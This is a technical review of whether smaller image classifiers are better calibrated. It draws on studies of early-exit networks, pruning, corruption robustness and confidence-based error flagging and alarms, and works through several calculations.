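Small and large networks trained separately differ in more than size. The large one is usually more accurate, and after the same number of epochs it has often fitted its training set more closely. Early exits and pruning allow tighter comparisons. An early exit shares its training data and many of its weights with the full network, and a pruned network is a trained network with most of its weights removed. If small size in itself reduces overconfidence, early exits and pruned networks should be less overconfident than the full networks they come from.

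### How exits share a network

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six exits to ordinary convolutional networks, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each exit shrinks the layer's feature maps to 4 by 4 or smaller and passes them to one fully connected layer, which outputs class probabilities. Each image therefore gets seven predictions, six from the exits and one from the last layer.

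The exits can learn in two ways. In one, the original network stays frozen and only the exits train. In the other, everything trains together on a weighted sum of losses,

L = L_final + Σ_i τ_i L_i

where L_i is the loss at exit i. Its weight τ_i starts at 0.01 and rises to the exit's share of the total computation.

Early exits don't give a clean test of size, whether they are trained on a frozen network or jointly with it. In a frozen network, the intermediate layers have learned features for later layers to use, and the exit must classify from those features. In joint training, the losses at all the exits shape the shared layers, so an exit isn't equivalent to a small network trained alone. The choice also affects accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the best exit of a ResNet-56 reached 50.1% accuracy with the network frozen and 54.1% with joint training, while the original network reached 53.9%.

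Early exits aren't always small. The six exits that Kaya and colleagues added to a MobileNet raised its parameter count from 3.4 million to 11.2 million, so together they had more than twice as many parameters as the original network.

### Correct answers that later layers change

A frozen VGG-16 with six exits classified 59% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly at its last layer. It misclassified another 16% there even though at least one earlier exit had classified them correctly. Kaya and colleagues call this destructive overthinking and found it in up to half of a network's errors. They suggest that the first exit recognises the most prominent object, while later layers pick up misleading details. In one picture, the first exit recognised a banana from its general shape, but the last layer focused on the exposed tip and predicted "ice cream".

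This count is weak evidence for shallow networks, because it includes a picture if any of the seven exits classifies it correctly, and picking that exit requires knowing the correct label. The correct exits also had low confidence, averaging about 0.3 on the pictures that the last layer got wrong, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. A rule that stops at the first confident exit would skip most of them.

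Disagreement between the exits was a better sign of error than confidence was. Kaya and colleagues measured it by adding up the distances between the last layer's probabilities and those of each exit. Of the 4,135 pictures that VGG-16 misclassified, 980 had higher confidence than the average correct prediction, but only 228 had less disagreement. This shows a benefit of comparing exits at several depths, but doesn't show that the shallow exits are better calibrated.

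Their clearest case of shallow layers resisting a disturbance was a VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it classify a picture as "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. On pictures with the square, accuracy fell from 87% at the fourth exit to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the last layer. Unlike the square, fog and noise affect the whole picture and were not part of the training, so they may not produce the same pattern.

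### Exits on corrupted pictures

Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, repeated the experiment with 15 corruptions. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-56 jointly with six exits, then compared ordinary networks with an ideal rule that always stops at the first correct exit. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Test set | VGG-16, ordinary | VGG-16, ideal rule | ResNet-56, ordinary | ResNet-56, ideal rule |
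|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.2 | 96.4 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 70.4 | 80.3 | 66.7 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.4 | 61.5 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Corruption increased the ideal rule's advantage, from 5 to 13 points for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Some of that is luck, because seven independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right one 52% of the time. With a hundred classes the figure is only 7%, so the gains of 15 and 18 points on CIFAR-100-C are harder to attribute to luck. The shallow layers evidently keep some useful information about corrupted images that the last layer loses.

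Practical rules for when to stop captured almost none of the ideal rule's gain. Mehra and colleagues tried stopping when an exit's confidence was high enough, when several exits in a row agreed, or when a picture's nearest neighbours in the training set got the same answer. All three improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by only about 1 point over using the last layer. On average, they fell short of the ideal rule by 5 points more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones.

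They attribute this to poor calibration, which worsened at every exit. It led to both underthinking, where the network stops before the first exit that would have been right, and overthinking, where it passes a correct exit and stops at a wrong one. Corruption increased both, and raising the confidence threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking.

The rise in underthinking is some evidence against the idea that shallow classifiers become suitably cautious on corrupted inputs. With the confidence rule, an exit causes underthinking only if it is wrong and still passes the threshold (or if no exit passes it and the most confident one is wrong). Early exits were therefore often too confident when they were wrong. They might still have been less overconfident than the last layer on the same pictures, which the underthinking rate doesn't measure.

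AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images and penalises inconsistent predictions, improved calibration at the exits on both clean and corrupted data without making the network smaller. It also reduced underthinking and overthinking. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics on the corrupted images raised accuracy by about 10 points but improved calibration much less.

### Overconfident exits

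Intermediate exits can be badly overconfident even on clean images. In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) studied MSDNet, an architecture designed for early exits. It keeps coarse and fine features available at every depth and uses dense connections between layers to reduce interference between the exits. On CIFAR-100, the second-to-last exit of one MSDNet classified 69% of images correctly but made many of its errors with high confidence.

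They trained the design at three sizes on each of three datasets. The table gives the ECE, averaged over a range of computing budgets:

| Training data | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Only the ImageNet results support the claim that smaller networks are better calibrated. On ImageNet, calibration also worsened as the compute budget grew and more images reached the deeper exits. Size made little difference on CIFAR-100, and the larger networks were slightly better calibrated on Caltech-256.

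The difference between the first and last rows is more striking than the trend within either. The networks are nearly identical, with about 23 to 62 million parameters, but they were trained on only 23,107 pictures for Caltech-256 and 1.2 million for ImageNet. Calibration error was three to nine times higher on the smaller dataset. Meronen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which fits the capacity argument if "small" means small relative to the training data. The Caltech networks also trained for twice as many epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. When a network's confidence is close to 100% on every input, its ECE approaches its error rate, which may be why the more accurate large networks scored better on Caltech-256.

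*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) does find a large MSDNet more overconfident than a small one on small images. According to the paper, overconfident early layers make the network stop too soon. Its remedy is to replace an exit's confidence with the accuracy that exit achieved on held-out images at similar confidence. Like temperature scaling fitted on clean images, this method could fail on foggy images.

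Averaging the exits, weighted by the computation each uses, lowered the ECE of one of Meronen and colleagues' small networks from 0.182 to 0.080 on CIFAR-100 but raised that of another from 0.019 to 0.055 on ImageNet. As with deep ensembles, averaging can leave a well-calibrated network underconfident. An ensemble of exits may therefore look better calibrated on corrupted images even if no single exit is.

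An exit is also a poor substitute for a separate network that uses a similar amount of computation. On CIFAR-100, MSDNet was more accurate than ordinary ResNets and DenseNets but worse calibrated. It also has more parameters for the same computation. The small version has 1.42 million, compared with 0.28 million for a ResNet-20 that uses about as much computation. Joint training, the architecture and the number of parameters could each explain the difference in calibration.

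### The claim about exits and fog

Ghanathe and Wilton say that early exits are better at registering epistemic uncertainty, which they associate with blur and partly with fog, and that deeper layers are better at registering noise. The figures they cite come from their separately trained ResNets with one to four stacks, so this evidence does not test early exits directly.

An early exit can behave quite differently from a separate network of the same depth. Ghanathe and Wilton added simple exits after the first and second stacks of a three-stack ResNet. These exits had accuracies of 0.602 and 0.707, and the final output had 0.84. Separately trained networks with one, two and three stacks had reached 0.72, 0.78 and 0.87. The training recipes may have differed, since the two three-stack networks differ by 3 points, but that is too small to explain the 12-point gap at the first exit.

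Their own method gives more direct evidence, because its extra output layers borrow weights from the exits. Its average confidence fell by 25% under fog and 20% under Gaussian noise, compared with 18% and 12% for the plain three-stack network. But the method also averages several outputs, which could lower confidence on its own. Compared with a version that had the same outputs but no borrowed weights, it reduced the NLL on clean pictures by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on Tiny ImageNet. This suggests that the exits' weights help, although accuracy on Tiny ImageNet also improved.

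In another of their experiments, larger exits did better than very small ones. They built an ensemble from the exits of the same small ResNet, with and without extra layers at each exit. In their standard version, the extra layers added 397,000 parameters to a network of 78,600. On corrupted pictures, the ensemble had an NLL of 1.26 and an F1 score of 0.64 with the extra layers, compared with 1.46 and 0.57 without them. Some of the improvement in NLL must come from higher accuracy.

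Meronen and colleagues' results don't refute Ghanathe and Wilton's claim, because the set-ups have little in common. The first exit of Meronen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 MSDNets has 300,000 parameters, almost four times as many as Ghanathe and Wilton's whole three-stack ResNet. Meronen and colleagues also made their comparison on clean images, and their loss gives every exit equal weight.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

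Pruning reduces the number of parameters without removing layers. In iterative magnitude pruning, an experimenter trains a network, deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their values at or near the start of training, and trains again. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so about 11% of the original weights are left after ten rounds and 1% after twenty.

Arora, Irto and colleagues pruned networks of many sizes this way in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023), and kept the version of each with the lowest test error. They first shuffled some of the training labels, 20% in the main experiments, so that a network could fit its training set perfectly only by memorising mistakes. A ResNet-18 with 23.7 million parameters did best on CIFAR-10 after 27 rounds of pruning, which left about 57,000 parameters. Its error rate fell from 0.137 to 0.129.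 A smaller version that started with 128,000 parameters ended with 17,000.

The best pruned networks no longer fitted all their training labels. They test the capacity argument more directly than a comparison that varies the amount of data, because the network itself lacks the capacity to memorise all the labels. Consistent with the argument, the full networks were overconfident on artificial data with known class probabilities, while the pruned ones were almost perfectly calibrated. Small networks that had never been pruned did about as well, which suggests that size mattered more than the pruning procedure.

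On real pictures the pruned networks were also less confident, but their calibration was worse:

| Data | ECE, full network | ECE, pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.052 | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.101 | 0.122 |

The full networks were overconfident and the pruned ones underconfident. Arora and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the shuffled training labels, since the pruned networks were well calibrated when the test labels had the same noise. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a network is right on 87% of CIFAR-10 pictures, replacing 20% of the labels at random would reduce its agreement with the labels to about 72%. A confidence of 0.72 would then be correct for the noisy labels but 0.15 too low for the true ones, which is fairly close to the measured calibration error of 0.122.

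The underconfidence may therefore disappear with clean labels, and so might part of the benefit of pruning. Arora and colleagues mention a contrary result by Yang and colleagues (2023), who found a pruned ResNet-50 overconfident on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues didn't use label noise, and their pruning method doesn't restart training from the initial weights.

### Compressed networks under corruption

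Arora and colleagues tested only clean pictures, and pruning may do more damage on corrupted ones. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that pruned networks whose accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures had barely changed lost more accuracy than unpruned networks when the pictures were corrupted. But the damage depends on the pruning method. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) showed that some compressed networks match or exceed the robustness of their full-sized versions.

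A pruned network that loses more accuracy than the full network isn't necessarily more overconfident, because it may start out underconfident, as the pruned networks of Arora and colleagues did. Recalibration could then reverse which network is more overconfident, as in comparisons between sizes. A pruning study that reported accuracy and confidence on clean and corrupted pictures, before and after recalibration, would show whether this happens in real networks.

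Distillation, which trains one network to imitate others, doesn't reliably pass on good calibration. Ghanathe and Wilton tested Hydra, a network with several small output heads that each imitate one member of an ensemble. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.015, an ordinary network 0.049 and Hydra 0.069. Ghanathe and Wilton think Hydra's heads were too small to learn what the ensemble had learned.

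Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits and leaves the number of parameters unchanged. In Ferdous's test on damaged food photographs, it reduced the smaller model's accuracy only slightly but made its word probabilities much less useful for predicting its errors. An engineer who compresses a model to fit a small device could miss this problem by checking only accuracy.

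## Whether the network that flags more inputs catches more errors

People debating network size often overlook the difference between losing confidence and detecting errors. Even solid evidence that small networks lose more confidence on foggy pictures would not show that they flag the pictures they got wrong. If a person reviews every flagged picture, the errors that do harm are in the pictures the network didn't flag.

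### Three separate questions

Studies of overconfidence under corruption may examine how far confidence falls, whether it matches accuracy, or whether it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference between calibration and error detection with two imaginary classifiers that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but an investor can't use its confidence to decide which trades to avoid. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions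 never loses money. Model B still scores worse on ECE (0.4 against 0), NLL (0.93 against 0.23) and the Brier score (0.54 against 0.096).

A large fall in confidence doesn't guarantee useful flags either. Suppose fog lowers a network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 on every picture, and the network gets 60% of them right. Its average confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but no threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers. Suppose another network, equally accurate in the same fog, has a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.93 when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident and its confidence has hardly changed, but a threshold of 0.94 would catch every error. Finding that threshold would require labelled foggy pictures, though, which a device in the field doesn't have.

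### A thousand corrupted images

We learn little from the number of inputs a network flags unless we also know the number of errors. In this invented example, a small and a large network classify the same 1,000 corrupted images.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 600 | 300 |
| Images flagged | 400 | 250 |
| Errors among the flagged images | 350 | 200 |
| Errors that pass unflagged | 250 | 100 |
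| Error rate among unflagged images | 42% | 13% |

The small network flags more images, and 88% of its flags are errors, compared with 80% for the large network. It still lets through two and a half times as many errors, because it made twice as many to begin with. Someone who saw only the flagged images would miss this and probably prefer the small network. If images were flagged at random, 60% of the small network's flags would be errors, compared with 30% of the large network's, so the large network's flags improve more on chance.

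Better flagging would not easily make up for the small network's lower accuracy. If the small network caught 430 of its 600 errors (72%), it would catch a larger share than the large network does (67%) but would still miss 170. It would have to catch 500 to miss only 100, as the large network does.

An extreme case shows how much the accuracy gap matters. Suppose the small network's confidence ranks its errors perfectly, so that every image it flags is an error, while the large network flags images at random. If each network flags F images, with F at most 600, then 600 − F of the small network's errors go unflagged, compared with an average of 300 − 0.3F for the large one. The small network leaves fewer errors unflagged only when F is above 428. Anyone who can review less than about 43% of the images would therefore do better with the large network, even though its flags are random.

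These accuracies are invented, and if the networks were equally accurate, the comparison would depend only on the quality of their flags. The four ResNets that Ghanathe and Wilton compared come close to that case, with accuracies of 0.20 to 0.27 on corrupted pictures. But roughly three quarters of their answers are wrong, so sorting individual pictures makes little sense, and it would be more useful to know that the whole stream has become unreliable.

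### An alarm for the whole stream

Ghanathe and Wilton's monitor is an alarm of this kind. It goes off when the network's mean confidence over a sliding window of the last 100 predictions drops below a threshold ρ. To test it, they first run a network on clean data and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its accuracy over a sliding window of the same length. Then they append a corrupted set to the clean one and run the network on both. An alarm counts as correct if the accuracy in the window that triggered it is at or below μ − 3σ. They need labels only to score the alarm.

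If a network classifies 91% of clean digits correctly and its errors are independent, σ is about √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100), or 0.029. A window then counts as a real drop only if its accuracy falls to about 0.82.

Ghanathe and Wilton repeat the test for values of ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each value they average the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the recall (the share of real drops that trigger an alarm) over all the corruptions, and they report the area under the resulting curve. In a separate test on clean and corrupted data, they use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates individual errors from correct answers. QUTE in the table is their own method, and SpeechCmd-C is a set of spoken words damaged by noise, filtering and similar effects.

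| Method | Alarm, MNIST-C | Alarm, SpeechCmd-C | Single errors, digits | Single errors, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| G-ODIN | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hydra | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

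QUTE gives the best warnings on speech and ties for first on digits. The methods compared are all built on the same small network, though, so the results can't show whether a smaller plain network would give better warnings than a larger one. The number of parameters doesn't predict the ranking. The deep ensemble has about twice as many as the plain network, but its warning score on digits is only 0.01 better.

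A method can also do well on one of the two tests but not the other. On digits, the deep ensemble was much better than the plain network at telling single errors from right answers (0.85 against 0.75) but hardly better as an alarm. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC for single errors, 0.87, although Ghanathe and Wilton report that its alarm did poorly on every dataset. A threshold on single predictions can use small differences between right and wrong answers, whereas the alarm depends on a drop in the average.

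The alarm test's scores are hard to compare, partly because its thresholds are 0.1 apart, which is coarse for an overconfident network. If the network's average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.93, a threshold of 0.9 would never trigger and a threshold of 1.0 would always trigger, so the test would miss a fall that a threshold of 0.95 would detect. Part of QUTE's advantage may come from its lower confidence, which crosses more of the tested thresholds as it falls.

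Each method's accuracy on clean inputs also determines what counts as a drop. A network with an accuracy of only 0.35 on clean Tiny ImageNet pictures has a σ of about 0.048, so its accuracy can fall to 0.25 without counting as a drop. A random alarm's score equals the share of windows with a real drop, which varies with the method and the severity. On CIFAR-10-C, QUTE's score rose from 0.30 at severity 1 to 0.78 at severity 5, but a random alarm's score would have risen too.

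On unfamiliar classes, flagging low-confidence inputs can be worse than flagging at random. When Ghanathe and Wilton mixed clothing images with correctly classified digits, the plain digit network's AUROC was 0.07. This means a random clothing image had higher confidence than a random correct digit about 93% of the time, so a threshold would have flagged the digits first. The early-exit ensemble built on the same small network reached 0.85, so the network's features did not make the failure unavoidable.

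### The cost of abstaining

Flagging also has a cost, since someone must review the picture or do without an answer. Minderer and colleagues include this cost in a comparison of two BiT networks. The larger, R152x4, had an error rate 0.08 lower on clean ImageNet pictures, while the smaller, R50x1, had an ECE 0.009 lower. A user can accept a prediction and pay c if it is wrong, or abstain and pay a fixed cost a:

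cost per picture = c · P(accepted and wrong) + a · P(abstained)

The larger, more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, whatever the ratio of c to a. Minderer and colleagues found much the same for pairs of different sizes in other families. They also compared a ViT with a ResNeXt whose error rate was 0.03 lower but whose ECE was 0.03 higher, and the ResNeXt had the lower penalty in most practical settings. They therefore recommend choosing the most accurate network in a family when the network can abstain.

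This comparison is stronger evidence for large networks than for the value of calibration. Both networks abstain at the same rate, so they incur the same penalty for abstaining and differ only in how many errors they fail to flag. That number depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the errors. Halving the distance of every confidence from 1 could make a network's calibration much worse or much better, but the ranking would stay the same, and so would the total penalty.

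Calibration matters when a user sets the confidence threshold from the costs of mistakes and reviews. Suppose a mistake costs $10 and a review costs $1. The user should then accept a picture only when the chance of an error is below 10%, which for a calibrated network means a confidence above 0.9. If fog leaves the network with a confidence of 0.95 on pictures it gets right only 60% of the time, the user accepts them all, expecting errors to cost an average of $0.50 per picture, but they actually cost $4. Testing the network at a fixed abstention rate does not reveal this failure, because the network then flags its least confident pictures, however high their confidence.

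The published cost maps cover clean ImageNet images and ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions. They don't cover the synthetic corruptions, on which the larger networks were usually better calibrated and more accurate.

### Ranking errors in 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured error ranking in 523 public ImageNet classifiers, again on clean pictures. Their main measure, the AUROC for errors, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 with a median of 0.85. They also measured coverage, the share of pictures a network can accept while keeping its accuracy on them above a required level.

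A network with lower overall accuracy can be the better choice when low-confidence predictions are rejected. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than a ViT-B/32 trained with SAM, but no confidence threshold raises its accuracy on accepted pictures above 95%, presumably because some of its errors are among its most confident predictions. The ViT exceeds 95% whenever it accepts less than half the pictures. Another ViT reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of pictures it was most confident about.

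Across all the classifiers, size had almost no correlation with expected calibration error (ECE). Within a family the correlation was usually strong, but its direction depended on the family. Larger networks had worse calibration and better error ranking in DLA, a convolutional family, while the reverse was true in XCiT, a transformer family. Choosing a size by ECE alone would therefore tend to select the worse error detector in both families.

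A small network can rank its errors well. Two ViTs, with 22 and 36 million parameters, ranked their errors better than Plex L, a large transformer that its developers pretrained on 4 billion images partly to improve its uncertainty estimates. Training with distillation was the most reliable way to improve both ranking and calibration, while pruning without distillation improved neither.

Galil and colleagues also discuss an objection by Ding and colleagues (2019) that matters when comparing networks of different sizes. A less accurate network can get a higher AUROC because its extra errors are easy to detect. For example, a network might make five predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, where only those at 0.7 and 0.5 are wrong. There are six ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of them, so the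 AUROC is 0.83. If the prediction at 0.6 were also wrong, the AUROC would rise to 1, even though accuracy would drop from 60% to 40%.

Galil and colleagues reply that this change is artificial, since a real network that changes its answer would normally change its confidence too. They add that a network with perfect ranking is safer to use, because a user can reject all its errors. Among their classifiers, AUROC and accuracy were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03, which is good evidence against a general bias on clean pictures. Under heavy corruption, accuracy may differ far more between a small and a large network, so it is still worth reporting the number of errors that go unflagged alongside the AUROC.

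### Error detection under shift

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports both kinds of measure on shifted pictures. The table gives averages over the 75 sets of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, using plain confidence as the score. The last column gives the share of all pictures that a network accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible coverages.

| Network | AUROC for errors | Accepted and wrong |
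|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 9.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 9.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 15.5% |

The AUROCs are close, but EfficientNet-B4 lets through over half as many errors again as either of the others. On a single test set, the last column depends only on the accuracy A and the AUROC:

average share accepted and wrong = (1 − AUROC) · A · (1 − A) + ½(1 − A)²

The second term remains even if the ranking is perfect, because a network that accepts every picture also accepts all its errors. A rough calculation, treating the 77 sets as one, suggests that raising EfficientNet-B4's AUROC to the ViT's level would close only about a tenth of the gap between them. Most of the rest comes from the difference in accuracy. EfficientNet-B4 is the smallest of the three networks, with about 19 million parameters to the others' nearly 90 million each, but they also differ in design and training.

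Shin and Kim mainly aim to improve on plain confidence. Their detector, CANARY, takes a part of the image's features that confidence largely ignores, measures how unusual it is for the predicted class, and combines this measure with confidence. Across five networks, it matched or beat plain confidence on 382 of 385 shifted sets by their main measure, but the average gains were small. AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4.

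The gains were largest where plain confidence ranked errors badly, which gives some indirect evidence about size. Shin and Kim tested three sizes of ViT, and the number of sets on which CANARY at least matched confidence fell from 77 for the smallest to 74 for the middle size and 66 for the largest. They attribute the fall to there being less room for improvement. That would fit a large network whose confidence already ranks its errors well, but the losses on the largest ViT were all within the variation between random seeds.

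Plain confidence is a strong baseline even though networks are overconfident. On ViT-B/16, none of the 18 other existing scores that Shin and Kim tested had a higher average AUROC, and the Mahalanobis method did worse than chance, at 0.42. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also notes that large comparisons keep finding simple confidence scores hard to beat when classifiers are well trained.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports an AUROC of 0.815 for softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. The researchers also checked whether predictions stayed the same when they altered the image slightly. Combining this check with confidence raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when they fitted the combined score on labelled images with the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean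 ones.

The number of flagged inputs can show roughly how many answers are wrong, even when the flags miss many individual errors. The same study estimated accuracy on corrupted pictures from the share on which the network's confidence exceeded a threshold. These estimates were off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.091 when average confidence served as the estimate.

### A small network as the alarm for a large one

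Someone who prefers the large network for its accuracy might still run a small one beside it to flag inputs the large one may get wrong. Galil and colleagues' definition of a confidence score allows this, since the score may come from a separate network that doesn't affect the predictions. But their experiments compute confidence from each classifier's own outputs, so they don't test this arrangement.

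A small network's confidence relates to its own answer, which makes it harder to use for catching a large network's errors. Suppose that the small network misclassifies every one of the 1,000 corrupted images that the large network does, and flags these shared errors at the same rate as its other errors. Its 400 flags then include 175 of the large network's 300 errors and 225 images that the large network classified correctly. Flagging images by the large network's own confidence caught 200 of its errors, with 50 unnecessary flags.

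The assumption of equal rates may be too pessimistic. Pictures that both networks misclassify are probably harder than those that only the small one misclassifies, so the small network might flag them more often. If it flagged all 300, it would be the better error detector. The outcome depends on how closely the small network's flags match the large network's errors, and neither network's calibration measures this.

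Using both networks' flags would catch more errors, but so would lowering the large network's own threshold, so a fair comparison would keep the total number of flags the same. Disagreement between the two networks' answers could also signal errors. Kaya and colleagues found that disagreement between a network's exits predicted errors better than confidence did. But disagreement between networks of very different accuracy would also produce many false alarms. In the example, the small network is wrong on at least 300 pictures that the large one gets right, and disagreement would flag all of them.

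On a device with 256 KB of memory, the large network would have to run elsewhere, and the small one would send it only the pictures it flags. The small network's unflagged errors would go uncorrected. Under the same assumptions as before, there would be 250 of these, and the large network would make another 175 errors on the pictures it receives, for a total of 425. Sending every picture to the large network would give 300 errors.

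The small network looks more promising as an alarm for the whole stream, because it would only have to detect that conditions have changed. Kuang and Xia needed fewer than 30 severely corrupted pictures to detect such a change with a ResNet-20. But the small network's response may depend on the corruption, as the contrast between fog and noise suggests, and fog that disrupts it may barely affect the large network. Ghanathe and Wilton's test could measure both problems if the confidence in each window came from the small network and the accuracy from the large one.
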